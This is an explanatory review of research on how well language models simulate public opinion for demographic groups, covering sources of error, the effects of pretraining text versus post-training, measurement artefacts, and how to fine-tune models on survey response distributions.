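Take an invented question on which 50 percent of the public agrees, including 56 percent of university graduates. Assuming the average for graduates gives an error of 6 points. A model can beat that only by moving in the right direction and not too far:

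| Model's figure for graduates | What the model has done | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Reversed the difference | 12 points |
| 50% | Erased the difference | 6 points |
| 59% | Exaggerated it by half | 3 points |
| 62% | Doubled it | 6 points |
| 68% | Tripled it | 12 points |

If a group differs from the average by *d* points and a model estimates the difference as *k* × *d*, the model's error is |*k* − 1| × |*d*|. Using the average as the estimate for the group gives an error of |*d*|, so the model is more accurate only if *k* is between 0 and 2. If the model also gets the public's average wrong, it can be less accurate even when *k* is 1. If graduates are somewhat more likely to agree, a model that exaggerates the difference can therefore be less useful to a pollster than one that ignores education.

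Across all questions, Ratto found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models also misjudged which groups answer a question alike and which differ, and they rarely identified the groups that differed most. This may be the worst of the errors for someone designing a health campaign, who breaks results down by group to find out who needs a different approach.

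The three models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different directions on the same question. Averaging several models might cancel some of these errors, but it would also hide how unreliable each model's answer for a group is.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study, evaluated commercial "digital twins", survey respondents that a model simulates from personal profiles. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

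A simple lean toward the Democrats would explain the errors about Republicans but not those about Black adults. Most Black voters support the Democratic Party, so a model with Democratic views should represent their views relatively well. It could still misrepresent Black adults by giving them the views of a typical liberal, which many of them don't hold.

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found that its simulated Democrats and Republicans were too close to an even split, whereas Pew's were too far apart. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest synthetic poll it could, after three earlier studies with mostly discouraging results. The error averaged 6.6 points for the public overall, but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Verasight concludes that such samples can recover the overall shape of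 partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but fail on almost everything else.

The contrast between 6.6 points and 13.8 shows why a model's accuracy on the national figure is poor evidence of its accuracy on groups. If 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support a policy, and a model estimates 76 and 24 percent, it is 14 points too low for Democrats and 14 too high for Republicans. If the parties are the same size, these errors cancel and the model's estimate of total support is exactly right.

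The results for race are more consistent than those for party. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), an earlier Verasight report, found errors averaging about 8 points for subgroups and reaching 15 points for Black respondents. Verasight and Pew both interview people, and Verasight has a direct commercial interest in the failure of synthetic polls. But Ratto's academic study reached a similar result on race, so the finding is hard to attribute to that interest.

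Some of the extra error for minorities may come from small survey samples. If 100 people from a group answer a question and split evenly, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, compared with about 3 points for 1,000 people. Even a perfect model would seem to do worse on the smaller group. But sample size can't explain the whole pattern, because models also do worse on Republicans and people with less education, who are large groups in any national survey.

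### Do models exaggerate group differences or erase them?

The evidence seems contradictory on whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Smith found that they exaggerate them. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which also tested synthetic respondents built from the records of real US panelists, found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most strongly for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. The models erased real differences between groups on some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on others.

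A single flaw, too little variety in a model's answers, could produce both results. Suppose a model gives every member of a group the answer that most of the group prefers. The table applies this rule to two invented questions.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, real people | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| First question, model | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Second question, real people | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
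| Second question, model | 100% | 100% | none |

The groups' majorities disagree on the first question, and the model turns a moderate gap into total opposition. On the second question the majorities agree, and the gap disappears. A researcher who asked mostly about party disputes would report that the model exaggerates differences between groups, while one who asked about trust in doctors might report that it erases them.

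This account probably explains only part of the conflict. It fits Smith's finding that some answers looked nearly universal. It also fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5's answers to World Values Survey questions about income inequality and gender roles were more uniform than people's. It doesn't explain how a model can reverse a difference, or why Verasight's simulated parties were too close to an even split. To make those errors, a model must be wrong about what a group's majority thinks or have no definite prediction for the group.

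A simulated group misrepresents people if its members vary too little. Sen and colleagues note that researchers in computational linguistics often define a representative sample as one that includes the full range of variability in a population. By that definition, a simulated group in which every member holds the majority view is unrepresentative, even if the model identified that view correctly, because it leaves out people such as Black conservatives and irreligious Southerners.

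### Which traits go untested

These results cover a narrow list of traits. Ratto's six are typical, and Zhou and colleagues used almost the same ones, replacing employment with whether someone lives in an urban or rural area. Kazemi and colleagues treated gender as binary to compare their results with official statistics, and they acknowledge that this leaves people out.

In their review of the field, Sen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the papers that listed the groups they compared included marginalised groups. More than a third of the papers did not define the population their findings applied to, and most of those that did studied only the United States. A claim that a model represents "gender" or "race" well may therefore rest on comparing men with women, or white with Black Americans, without examining smaller groups.

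Models are even harder to check on combinations of traits. A survey of 5,000 people may contain 600 Black adults but only a few dozen who are also over 65 and live in rural areas. Survey results for a group that small are too noisy to show whether a model is right. Pollsters would most like a cheap substitute for people who are expensive to reach, but these people often belong to groups too small to check a model against.

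### The complaint, part by part

The claim that models resemble high-income people is true of one kind of model in one kind of test. In OpinionQA, feedback-tuned models were closest to richer respondents in their default opinions, but base models were closest to poorer ones. The Americans ChatGPT invented had middling incomes. Ratto's more recent result shows lower accuracy for low-income groups, but this doesn't mean that a model gives poor people rich people's opinions, because a caricature of poverty would lower accuracy too. The erased differences in access to services come closest to supporting the claim, because a model that gives a poor family the same access as everyone else describes that family as better off than it is.

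The evidence for a skew toward educated people is stronger than the evidence for a skew toward rich people. The feedback-tuned models resembled educated respondents, GPT-3.5 left out most people without a high school diploma, and current models are less accurate for people with less education. All three errors favour the educated, even though the models and the kinds of skew differ. Because educated people also tend to earn more, some of what critics describe as a bias toward wealth may be a bias toward education. The studies would have to compare rich and poor people with the same schooling to separate the two.

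Some of the characters that models write skew male, particularly in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. But GPT-3.5 produced a list of Americans that was balanced by sex, and stories in those Western audits over-represented women. There is less evidence that models' opinions skew male. Santurkar and colleagues describe the shift after human feedback in terms of politics, education and wealth, and neither sex is among the groups that Ratto singles out for low accuracy. Where Ratto's models exaggerated differences between men and women, they misrepresented both.

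Heavy internet use is the least tested part of the complaint. Neither Ratto nor Zhou and colleagues divide people by time spent online, even though technology use is one of Ratto's topics. Kazemi and colleagues recruited their respondents through Facebook, so the models agreed with people who are online, but the study has no offline group for comparison. The poor match with people over 65 is indirect evidence at best. Older people use the internet less, but they also differ from the young in religion, marriage and politics, any of which could explain the mismatch.

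A direct test would not be difficult, because Pew already records how often its panelists use the internet to weight its surveys. A researcher could split one survey's respondents into those who are online almost constantly and those who rarely are, match the two groups on age, education and income, and see which group's answers are closer to a model's default opinions. The matching would be essential because Facebook's daily users and Reddit's users come from such different groups that a resemblance to "heavy internet users" could otherwise mean a resemblance to either.

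## Is the training text the cause?

A model's answers may over-represent certain people because those people wrote too much of its training text. Educated people in cities probably supply more than their share of the text, and assistants resemble educated people in some tests, but both could be true without one causing the other. If the text is the cause, a model trained on text alone should already show the skew, changing the text should change the answers, and the skew should favour roughly the same people across topics. The rival explanations are that post-training creates the skew, that the method of questioning does, or that the errors have no consistent direction.

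### Post-training

In OpinionQA, base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income respondents, and only the models tuned on human feedback gave answers resembling those of liberal, educated and higher-income respondents. Post-training is therefore an obvious possible cause of the skew toward those groups.

Post-training can change the opinions a model expresses. People who write example answers may put their own views into them, and developers' written guidelines determine which answers count as acceptable. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) quotes the guidance behind one safety benchmark, which is that a model should respond affirmatively or cautiously when it mentions data about disadvantaged groups, even if the data are correct. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but it could make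 a simulated public more tactful than the real one.

Reward training can also turn a modest preference among raters into near-unanimity in the model. The software raises the probability of high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. Under the usual way of converting raters' comparisons into scores, the theoretical end point for two answers, A and B, is

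new odds of A = old odds of A × (share of raters who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)^(1/β)

where β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either answer, and 60 percent of raters prefer A. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the odds of A rise from 1 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98 percent of the time. Real training may stop short of this point, but the formula shows how a model could lose most of the disagreement among its raters.

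In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for amplification by controlling whose opinions the post-training data contained. They took OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree: 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They set some of these questions aside and reworded each of the others 25 times for training. They then built 11 datasets for each pair of groups, varying the share of examples that gave one group's majority answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

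The researchers first trained three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to imitate the answers. They then trained some versions further with preference training, reinforcement learning, or both. Preference training uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers, while reinforcement learning samples several answers and rewards the better ones. To score a model, the researchers counted the questions on which its answer matched either group's majority and calculated the first group's share of those matches. For example, if 70 percent of the training examples carried Democrats' answers and 90 percent of the matches were with Democrats, the model would have amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

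Every sequence of training methods amplified the imbalance on questions the training had covered. The models' leaning also shifted on questions held back from training, but less strongly, and it changed little further once either group supplied more than about 70 percent of the examples. The sequence of methods affected amplification more than the choice of model or demographic trait. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with each group roughly matched that group's share of the data.

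Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a leaning after a model had acquired it, and found that success depended on the training method. They started with 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 percent. A second round of imitation on roughly balanced data brought all 11 to an even split. Preference training on balanced data left them close to where they started, and some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore balance with any mixture of data.

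This experiment partly supports the causal claim, since changing whose opinions were in the data changed the answers. But those data were a small post-training set, which a developer controls, not the vast body of internet text. The experiment also can't show how skewed commercial post-training data are. Ordinary post-training includes far fewer explicit survey answers, although a leaning can spread without them. When the researchers trained smaller models on the output of a model with a political leaning, the smaller models acquired it even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

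### The same text, before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is a more direct test, because the two share their original training text. Lyman and colleagues compared six such pairs from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. In their first study, the prompt described a person who liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, and the model completed that person's opinion of the group. They used 450 combinations of person, group and attitude, covering gender, race, religion, sexuality, party and, as a control, favourite colour.

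With the same prompt, about 40 percent of the post-trained models' answers contained moral commentary, compared with about 1 percent of the base models'. An instruction not to editorialise or respond as an AI assistant reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. Base models gave an opinion consistent with the prompt nearly 80 percent of the time, almost 20 percentage points more than post-trained models. A third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' answers were negative, compared with only about 9 percent of the post-trained models'.

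The second study had human answers for comparison. In earlier research, Americans had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Lyman and colleagues gave the models the traits of 1,322 of these respondents and asked for the same lists. Post-training turned lists that were too negative into lists that were too positive. It also made the words less extreme, which moved them further from what people wrote. But post-trained models came closer to people in how often they mentioned social groups, and it was usually easier to tell which party their simulated respondents supported.

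Both the human respondents and the base models were more negative about Republicans than about Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced that difference. If post-training simply moved models to the left, the difference would have grown. More likely, post-training discourages negative statements about any group, so a pollster who used a post-trained model to study hostility between the parties would underestimate it.

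*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer pairs on 59 economic questions from a 2019 ATP survey. Each model answered for the general public and for six groups, such as Republicans and upper-income people. In one test, the models answered in their own words as individual interviewees, and another model matched each answer to a survey option. In the other, the models stated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, measured in steps along the four-option scale. Dividing by three converts these distances to the 0-to-1 scale used earlier.

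| Model pair | Interview answers, base | Interview answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

An even spread over the options, which contains no information about opinion, scores 0.58. Two of the three post-trained models did worse than that when they answered as interviewees, but the same two beat both the even spread and their own base versions when they stated percentages. Post-training had therefore made their individual answers too similar without erasing what they had learned about public opinion. Setting a high temperature to encourage variety didn't solve the problem.

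Post-training also changed the differences between groups. In the interviews, base models shrank these differences to about 70 percent of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may be playing an assistant who is playing a Republican, which leaves less room for variety than playing a Republican directly. They also acknowledge the simpler possibility that post-training makes any output less varied. In either case, the original training text can't be the whole cause of the exaggeration, because the base models learned from the same text and understated the differences.

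The evidence covers only opinion on the economy, which divides strongly by party, so the same pattern may not hold for questions about health or family life. It is also limited to models of at most 32 billion parameters, since the leading developers don't release their base models.

### Could the method of questioning create the resemblance?

A model can seem to resemble a group without having learned anything about it. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the ACS to 43 models, ranging from 110 million parameters to GPT-4. The questions covered personal facts such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. They used the older method of comparing the probabilities of the option letters.

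All the models favoured whichever answer was labelled A, and this preference was strongest in the smallest models. Reversing the order of the options on the question about sex could make GPT-2 seem to represent a population with too many women instead of too few. Anyone who tested only one order could mistake this preference for a gender skew.

To remove this preference, the researchers asked each question with the options in different orders and averaged the results. They illustrate the method with a question about whether someone gave birth in the past year. When A means yes, the model puts 82 percent on A and 11 percent on B. When A means no, it puts 80 percent on A and 15 percent on B. After A and B are rescaled to total 100 percent, the first version gives 88 percent yes and the second 16 percent, for an average of 52 percent. The model mostly chose A whichever answer it stood for, while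 most people in the census data answer no.

After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to an even spread on every question, whatever their size or training text. The post-trained models' answers varied more between questions, but they were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census on only six of the 25 questions.

A model whose answers are split nearly evenly matches divided groups by accident, as happened with Mongolia. Suppose a model answers yes 50 percent of the time on every question, and a researcher compares it with two income groups on two invented questions. When a question has two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the model's share of yes answers and the group's.

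| | Lower-income people who agree | Higher-income people who agree | Model | Distance from lower-income | Distance from higher-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 55% | 80% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Question 2 | 85% | 60% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.10 |

A researcher would conclude that the model answers like the poor if the survey were full of questions like the first, and like the rich if it were full of questions like the second. The model is the same in both cases, and the apparent resemblance depends only on which group is more divided.

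Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the ATP questions that make up OpinionQA. Lower-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, whom base models seemed to resemble, had the most evenly spread answers among the income, ideology and religion groups. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent badly, had the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital-status groups. Reordering the options, as the OpinionQA researchers did, doesn't answer the objection, because a nearly even spread stays that way in any order.

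The opposite error could also create a false resemblance. A model that answered 100 percent yes to question 1 would be 0.20 from the higher-income group and 0.45 from the lower-income group, because the higher-income group is more united. In the OpinionQA data, lower-income people were the most divided of the income groups. Post-training that only reduced variety could therefore make a model seem to move toward higher-income people, provided it usually picked the majority answer. That couldn't explain why the models moved toward liberals, since a loss of variety has no political direction. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift after human feedback could be an artefact of the models' preference for certain answer letters and positions.

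The objection is weaker for newer models and other ways of asking. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, base models gave interview answers in free text, which has no option letters, and had a lower Wasserstein distance than an even spread in 20 of 21 comparisons. On total variation distance, which ignores the order of the options, they did better than an even spread in only 11 of 21. The objection applies even less when models state percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, had an average distance of 0.27 on the same questions, less than half that of an even spread.

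Checking whether a model reproduces the differences between groups is a better test of whether it has learned about them. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the real distance between each pair of their six groups and checked whether the models put the pairs in a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and about 0 for an unrelated one, was between 0.61 and 0.75 for base models. A model that spread its answers evenly for every group would show no differences between them, so the base models must have learned something about these groups from their training text.

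### Errors that favour no group for long

In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) argue that models have a strong bias on each question, but that the direction of the bias varies randomly from question to question. If so, it is a mistake to look for the group a model favours. In an early version of the paper, quoted in the reading notes *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), they attribute most of the error to the nature of language models and not to their training data alone.

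da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, describe the experiment in detail and reproduce its results. It used World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, from three rounds of the survey between 1995 and 2018. The researchers divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, with at least 20 people in each group. They then had models including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B answer interview-style prompts as members of each group.

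The models did worse than a simple statistical model based on the same traits, and only slightly better than a random shuffle of the survey answers. Their answers also varied too little between groups. On happiness, the typical distance between two groups on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in Mixtral's answers, less than a third as large.

When a model gives nearly the same answer for every group, it is most accurate for the groups whose real figures happen to be close to that answer. Suppose it estimates that 85 percent of any group is happy and 30 percent trusts other people. If 84 percent of retired people are actually happy and 45 percent trust others, while the figures for unemployed people are 60 and 29 percent, the model will seem biased towards retired people on happiness and unemployed people on trust. In the real data, a group's distance from the model's average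 answer explained up to 95 percent of the variation in error. This distance mattered more than the groups' demographic traits in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question.

This is strong evidence against treating every error as a social bias. A convincing case for social bias needs errors in the same direction across many questions, but four questions are too few to show that no consistent direction exists. A model could favour educated people on 60 percent of topics and still produce a mixed result on four. Random-looking errors don't rule out the training text as a cause, since different people write about religion than about happiness. But they count against the simpler claim that rich, male and heavily online authors dominate a model's answers on every subject.

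Models also don't always show too little variation between groups. The post-trained models in *Emulate or Estimate?* exaggerated the differences. Da Silva and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer models and found that some exaggerated the differences in religious attendance and trust.

### Experiments that change the text

The best evidence that training text shapes a model's opinions comes from changing the text and measuring the answers again. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from 2019. They collected six sets of text of similar size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sets from news outlets, and the same three from Reddit. They removed text that a classifier had marked as hateful, then trained copies of both models further on each set. This was ordinary training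 on text, with no example answers or ratings.

Before and after training the models on partisan text, the researchers had them respond to the 62 statements of the political compass test, an online quiz that scores social and economic views from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest reported change was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

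Most changes were much smaller. On the social scale, RoBERTa moved by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. More data and more training passes didn't push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the original training is hard to override, which would make the original text more important than anything added later.

They also divided each of the six sets into text from before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Models trained on the later text were mostly further from the political centre, which matches evidence that Americans had become more polarised. It is hard to attribute this result to post-training, because the models had none. However, the political compass test is a weak measure. The researchers list criticisms of its unclear scoring, vague statements and libertarian bias, and there are no results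 from a representative sample of the public to compare with the models' scores.

In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) tried to make models reflect the views of particular groups by training them on those groups' writing. They used 13 Reddit communities, with names such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives, where anyone may ask a question but only members of the group are supposed to answer. They paired post titles with popular replies of at most 75 words, aiming for 20,000 pairs per group. They left out people who had posted in related communities, such as those for liberals and for conservatives.

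The researchers then trained 11 adapters, one for each group they defined by politics, region, age or gender. The adapters were for Llama 2, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of added numbers that changes a model's output without changing the original model, so a user could switch between groups. A question about stricter gun laws produced a proposal for a national registry of guns and their owners from the liberal version, and a call for more guns from the conservative version.

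At the time, the evidence consisted largely of sample answers, some of which were hard to interpret. A summary table says the version for older people opposes stricter gun laws, although its full answer begins with "Yes". The version for women answered as an Australian mother, probably because women's posts on Reddit also reflect their nationality and age. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that each Reddit community represents only the members of a group who post there.

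*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) later compared *OpinionGPT* with real survey data. It put 193 World Values Survey questions to versions for ten groups, with 500 answers per question, and compared the results with those of phi-3, a small Microsoft model, with and without persona prompts. The versions trained on a group's own writing came closer to that group's real response distributions than phi-3 did with persona prompts. None of the training text came from the survey, so this is good evidence that a model picks up some of people's opinions from their ordinary writing. Neither this training nor persona prompting reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions.

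These experiments show that text can change a model's opinions, but not that training text causes the demographic skew. Their training sets were deliberately one-sided, with all the text coming from one political camp or community. A web crawl is a mixture in which one group may write somewhat more than another, and much of the text contains no opinions. A decisive experiment would be to train two models from scratch on text matched in subject, style and quality but written by people with different incomes, then give both models the same post-training. None of the experiments here did this. It would be expensive, and also difficult because web pages rarely identify their authors.

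### How much can each cause explain?

The resemblance between base models and lower-income people is probably mostly a measurement artefact. This helps the causal claim a little, because the resemblance had seemed to contradict it. But if base models' nearly even answers don't indicate which group the models favour, those answers aren't evidence for or against an influence from rich authors.

Post-training is the best-supported explanation for why feedback-tuned models resemble liberal, educated and higher-income people. It can amplify a small imbalance among raters or examples, and it changes models' answers even when their original training text is the same. Some of the shift toward richer groups may still come from less varied answers or a preference for certain answer letters. The training text probably supplies the opinions that post-training selects from, since raters can only reward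 answers a model can produce.

Post-training also explains much of why models exaggerate differences between groups, at least on economic questions. The tendency to give everyone nearly the same answer is better described as a general weakness of the models that Boelaert and colleagues tested. It accounts for many of the errors that change direction from one topic to the next. Neither cause explains why current models are less accurate for people with less education. Scarce or second-hand text about those people could be part of the reason, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

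Training text seems a more plausible cause of the male skew in generated stories than of the other skews, because the stories resemble existing film and television more than the population. But the research that found this skew didn't compare base models with their post-trained versions, so post-training could have added to it or reduced it.

Nobody has measured how much of the total skew each cause produces, and a single percentage for each would mean little because the causes affect different models and tests. The cause still matters for deciding when to apply a correction. If post-training produces much of the skew, the usual post-training may bring it back after a developer has corrected the base model.

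## How is a model fine-tuned on survey answers?

Survey fine-tuning trains a model directly on answers from a sample of the public, so it doesn't require knowing how much of the model's skew comes from its training text and how much from post-training. For example, Suh and colleagues built the SubPOP dataset from Pew's American Trends Panel for training and from the General Social Survey for testing.

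### From a survey file to training examples

Suh and colleagues first chose 3,229 multiple-choice questions from 53 ATP surveys. They left out questions with more than ten options, questions with redacted answers, and questions that depend on an earlier one, such as how strongly someone supports the party they have just named. Some of the remaining questions were fragments of longer lists, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reword them as lightly as possible. For example, the item "A cross" in a list of spiritual objects became "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?"

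A model could score well on a test question just because a near-copy was in its training data. To find such copies, the researchers used software that turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. They inspected the closest pairs by hand and found that a similarity threshold of 0.87 out of 1 caught every pair with the same meaning.

The next step is to calculate the weighted share of each group that chose each answer, counting only members who answered the question. Suh and colleagues did this for 22 groups, each defined by a single trait, such as living in the South, earning less than $30,000 or being Muslim. Pairing the 22 groups with 3,229 questions gives about 70,000 training examples.

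Each example needs a prompt that names the group and asks the question. For Southerners, the prompt opens with a question about where the respondent lives, already answered "South". It then includes an instruction to keep that answer in mind, followed by the survey question in the usual lettered format. The training target is the list of weighted shares, one for each letter. Researchers also have to decide whether to include refusals. Suh and colleagues keep "Refused" as an option, while Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) leave it out. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, the paper by Cao, Liu and colleagues, describes models trained on whole countries' answers to the World Values Survey.

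The options should also appear in different orders across examples, with each option keeping its share of the responses. Many models favour whatever is labelled A, and a model trained on a single order can learn which position is popular instead of which answer. For a scale that runs from "very worried" to "not at all worried", reversing the order is safer than scrambling it because the scale still makes sense. Cao and colleagues shuffled the options only when they tested a trained model. Its scores, where 1 means identical distributions, fell from a range of 0.78 to 0.89 to a range of 0.75 to 0.82. They consider this drop small compared with the gain from fine-tuning, but it suggests that part of what the model had learned depended on position.

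### The loss and one training step

Training requires a loss, a number that is larger the further the model is from its target. Suh and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If *p* is the share of people who chose an option and *q* is the model's probability for it, then

loss = sum over all options of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Suppose 20 percent of a group chose A, 50 percent B and 30 percent C, while the model favours A. The loss would be zero if the model's probabilities for the three answers matched those percentages.

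| | A | B | C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | |
| Model before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.365 |
| Gradient (model minus people) | 0.40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | |
| Model after the step | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.170 |

The three options contribute −0.220, 0.255 and 0.330 to the first loss. To reduce the loss, the training software uses the gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as the model's raw score for each option rises. For this loss, the gradient for each option is the model's share minus the people's share. A step of size one subtracts the gradient from the scores, so A's score falls by 0.4 and the other two rise by 0.2. This multiplies A's probability by *e*^−0.4 and the others by *e*^0.2. Rescaling the results to sum to one gives the last row, and the loss falls by more than half.

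In practice, the software changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the parameters that produce them. It does this in much smaller steps, using the average gradient over a batch of examples (256 at a time for most of Suh and colleagues' models). All questions and groups share these parameters, so training on one question can also change the answers to others. A model can therefore improve on questions that were not in its training data, but it can also get worse on some of them.

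The divergence used in SubPOP multiplies each term by the share of people who gave the answer, so the loss is high if the model almost rules out a common answer. If people split evenly between two answers and the model gives one of them a probability of only 0.01 percent, the loss is about 3.9, and it would rise without limit as that probability approached zero. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, use the divergence in the other direction, from the model to the people. The loss for the same mistake is then about 0.69 and can't go any higher. The SubPOP version therefore pushes a model more strongly to include every common answer, which is useful when the original fault is too little disagreement.

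However, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, unlike the Wasserstein distance, ignores the order of the options. Suh and colleagues tried training on the Wasserstein distance instead, but the distance on held-out questions was about the same. They kept the divergence because it also works for options with no order. Cao and colleagues got better results with the divergence than with three other losses, including one based on the Wasserstein distance.

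### Training a small added set of parameters

Changing every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. Suh and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set. Most of a model's parameters are in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W*, which has *m* rows and *n* columns, with

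*W* + (α ÷ *r*) × *A* × *B*

Here *A* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *n* columns. The rank, *r*, is a small number that limits how complex the change can be, and α sets the strength of the change. Multiplying *A* by *B* gives a matrix the same size as *W*, but training adjusts only the numbers in *A* and *B*.

Suh and colleagues set *r* to 8 and α to 32, and add LoRA to two matrices in each layer. In Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, each of these matrices has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. The *A* and *B* added to each matrix have 65,536 numbers in total. Across all 32 layers, LoRA adds 4.2 million trainable parameters, about 0.06 percent of the model's size.

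This saving may come with some loss of accuracy. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) recounts that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in the original GPT-3 experiments, with a ten-thousandth of the trainable parameters. Later comparisons were less favourable. In one that used the same training procedure for both methods, LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. However, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with LoRA stay closer to what they learned originally. That could help with questions that weren't in the survey, for which a model has to rely on its earlier knowledge.

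LoRA is also more sensitive than full fine-tuning to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, so several rates are worth trying. Training for too long can also be a problem. Namikoshi, Filipowicz and colleagues (2024), in *Using LLMs to Model the Beliefs and Preferences of Targeted Populations*, trained models for three passes through data from a survey about electric cars, then went back to the version from the first pass because the loss on held-out respondents had begun to rise.

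Researchers disagree about which model to start from. Suh and colleagues prefer base models because the chat model they tried put most of its probability on a single letter before fine-tuning. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the post-trained version of Llama 3 did worse than the base version before fine-tuning but slightly better afterward. In both cases survey fine-tuning comes last, so there is no later post-training to undo it.

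### Which answers to train on

The same survey can supply four kinds of training target. In the table, the group is people in the South, and their answers come from the worked example.

| Target | What the model learns from | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | South: 20% A, 50% B, 30% C | Combinations of traits; which answers the same person gave |
| Most popular answer | South: B | The same, plus all disagreement and the size of the lead |
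| Copies of answers | South: 10 copies of A, 25 of B, 15 of C | The same as the whole distribution, plus a little precision from rounding |
| Individual respondents | A married Southern woman of 46 with a degree and a job: B | Usually, the links between one person's answers |

Training only on the most popular answer can push a model in the wrong direction. In the worked example, 30 percent of people chose C, but the model gave it only 10 percent. Training on the whole distribution raises C's score. If the target is only B, the most popular answer, C's target share is zero, so the gradient for C is +0.1 and its score falls. The loss would keep falling until the model gave B 100 percent.

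Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B separately on three of these targets. On the OpinionQA questions, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.106 after training on the whole distribution and 0.163 after training on the most popular answer. The second result is only slightly better than the 0.178 for an even spread across the answers.

Copies did almost as well as the whole distribution, with 0.110 for 50 copies per question and 0.107 for 100. The remaining gaps are 0.004 and 0.001, while rounding can shift a share by up to 0.01 with 50 copies and 0.005 with 100. Suh and colleagues' own figures therefore don't support their claim that the gap is larger than rounding could cause. The clearer disadvantage of copies is that they require 50 or 100 times as many training examples.

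A model can also be trained on a single target answer per question for a whole country. Da Silva and colleagues trained models for Germany and Mexico with CultureLLM, a method that derives one answer to each question from a country's combined survey responses and adds paraphrases of the question. The resulting data contain no information about how answers differ between Mexican women and men, or between the old and the young.

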